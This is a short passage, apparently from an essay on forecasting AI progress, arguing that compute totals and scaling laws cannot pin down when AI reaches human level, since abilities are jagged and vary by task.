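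A total in FLOP cannot show that a particular method will work, because a data centre could perform 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations without learning anything. A company can use the anchors to estimate roughly what it can afford to try, and scaling laws to check whether its current method is still improving, but only on the error or score it measures.

There may also be no single threshold. Karpathy and Wei point out that AI's abilities are jagged, or uneven across tasks, and each ability seems to need a different amount of computation, data and checking. On this view, machines will match people at different tasks in different years, and the date for "human-level" AI will depend heavily on which tasks a forecaster includes.
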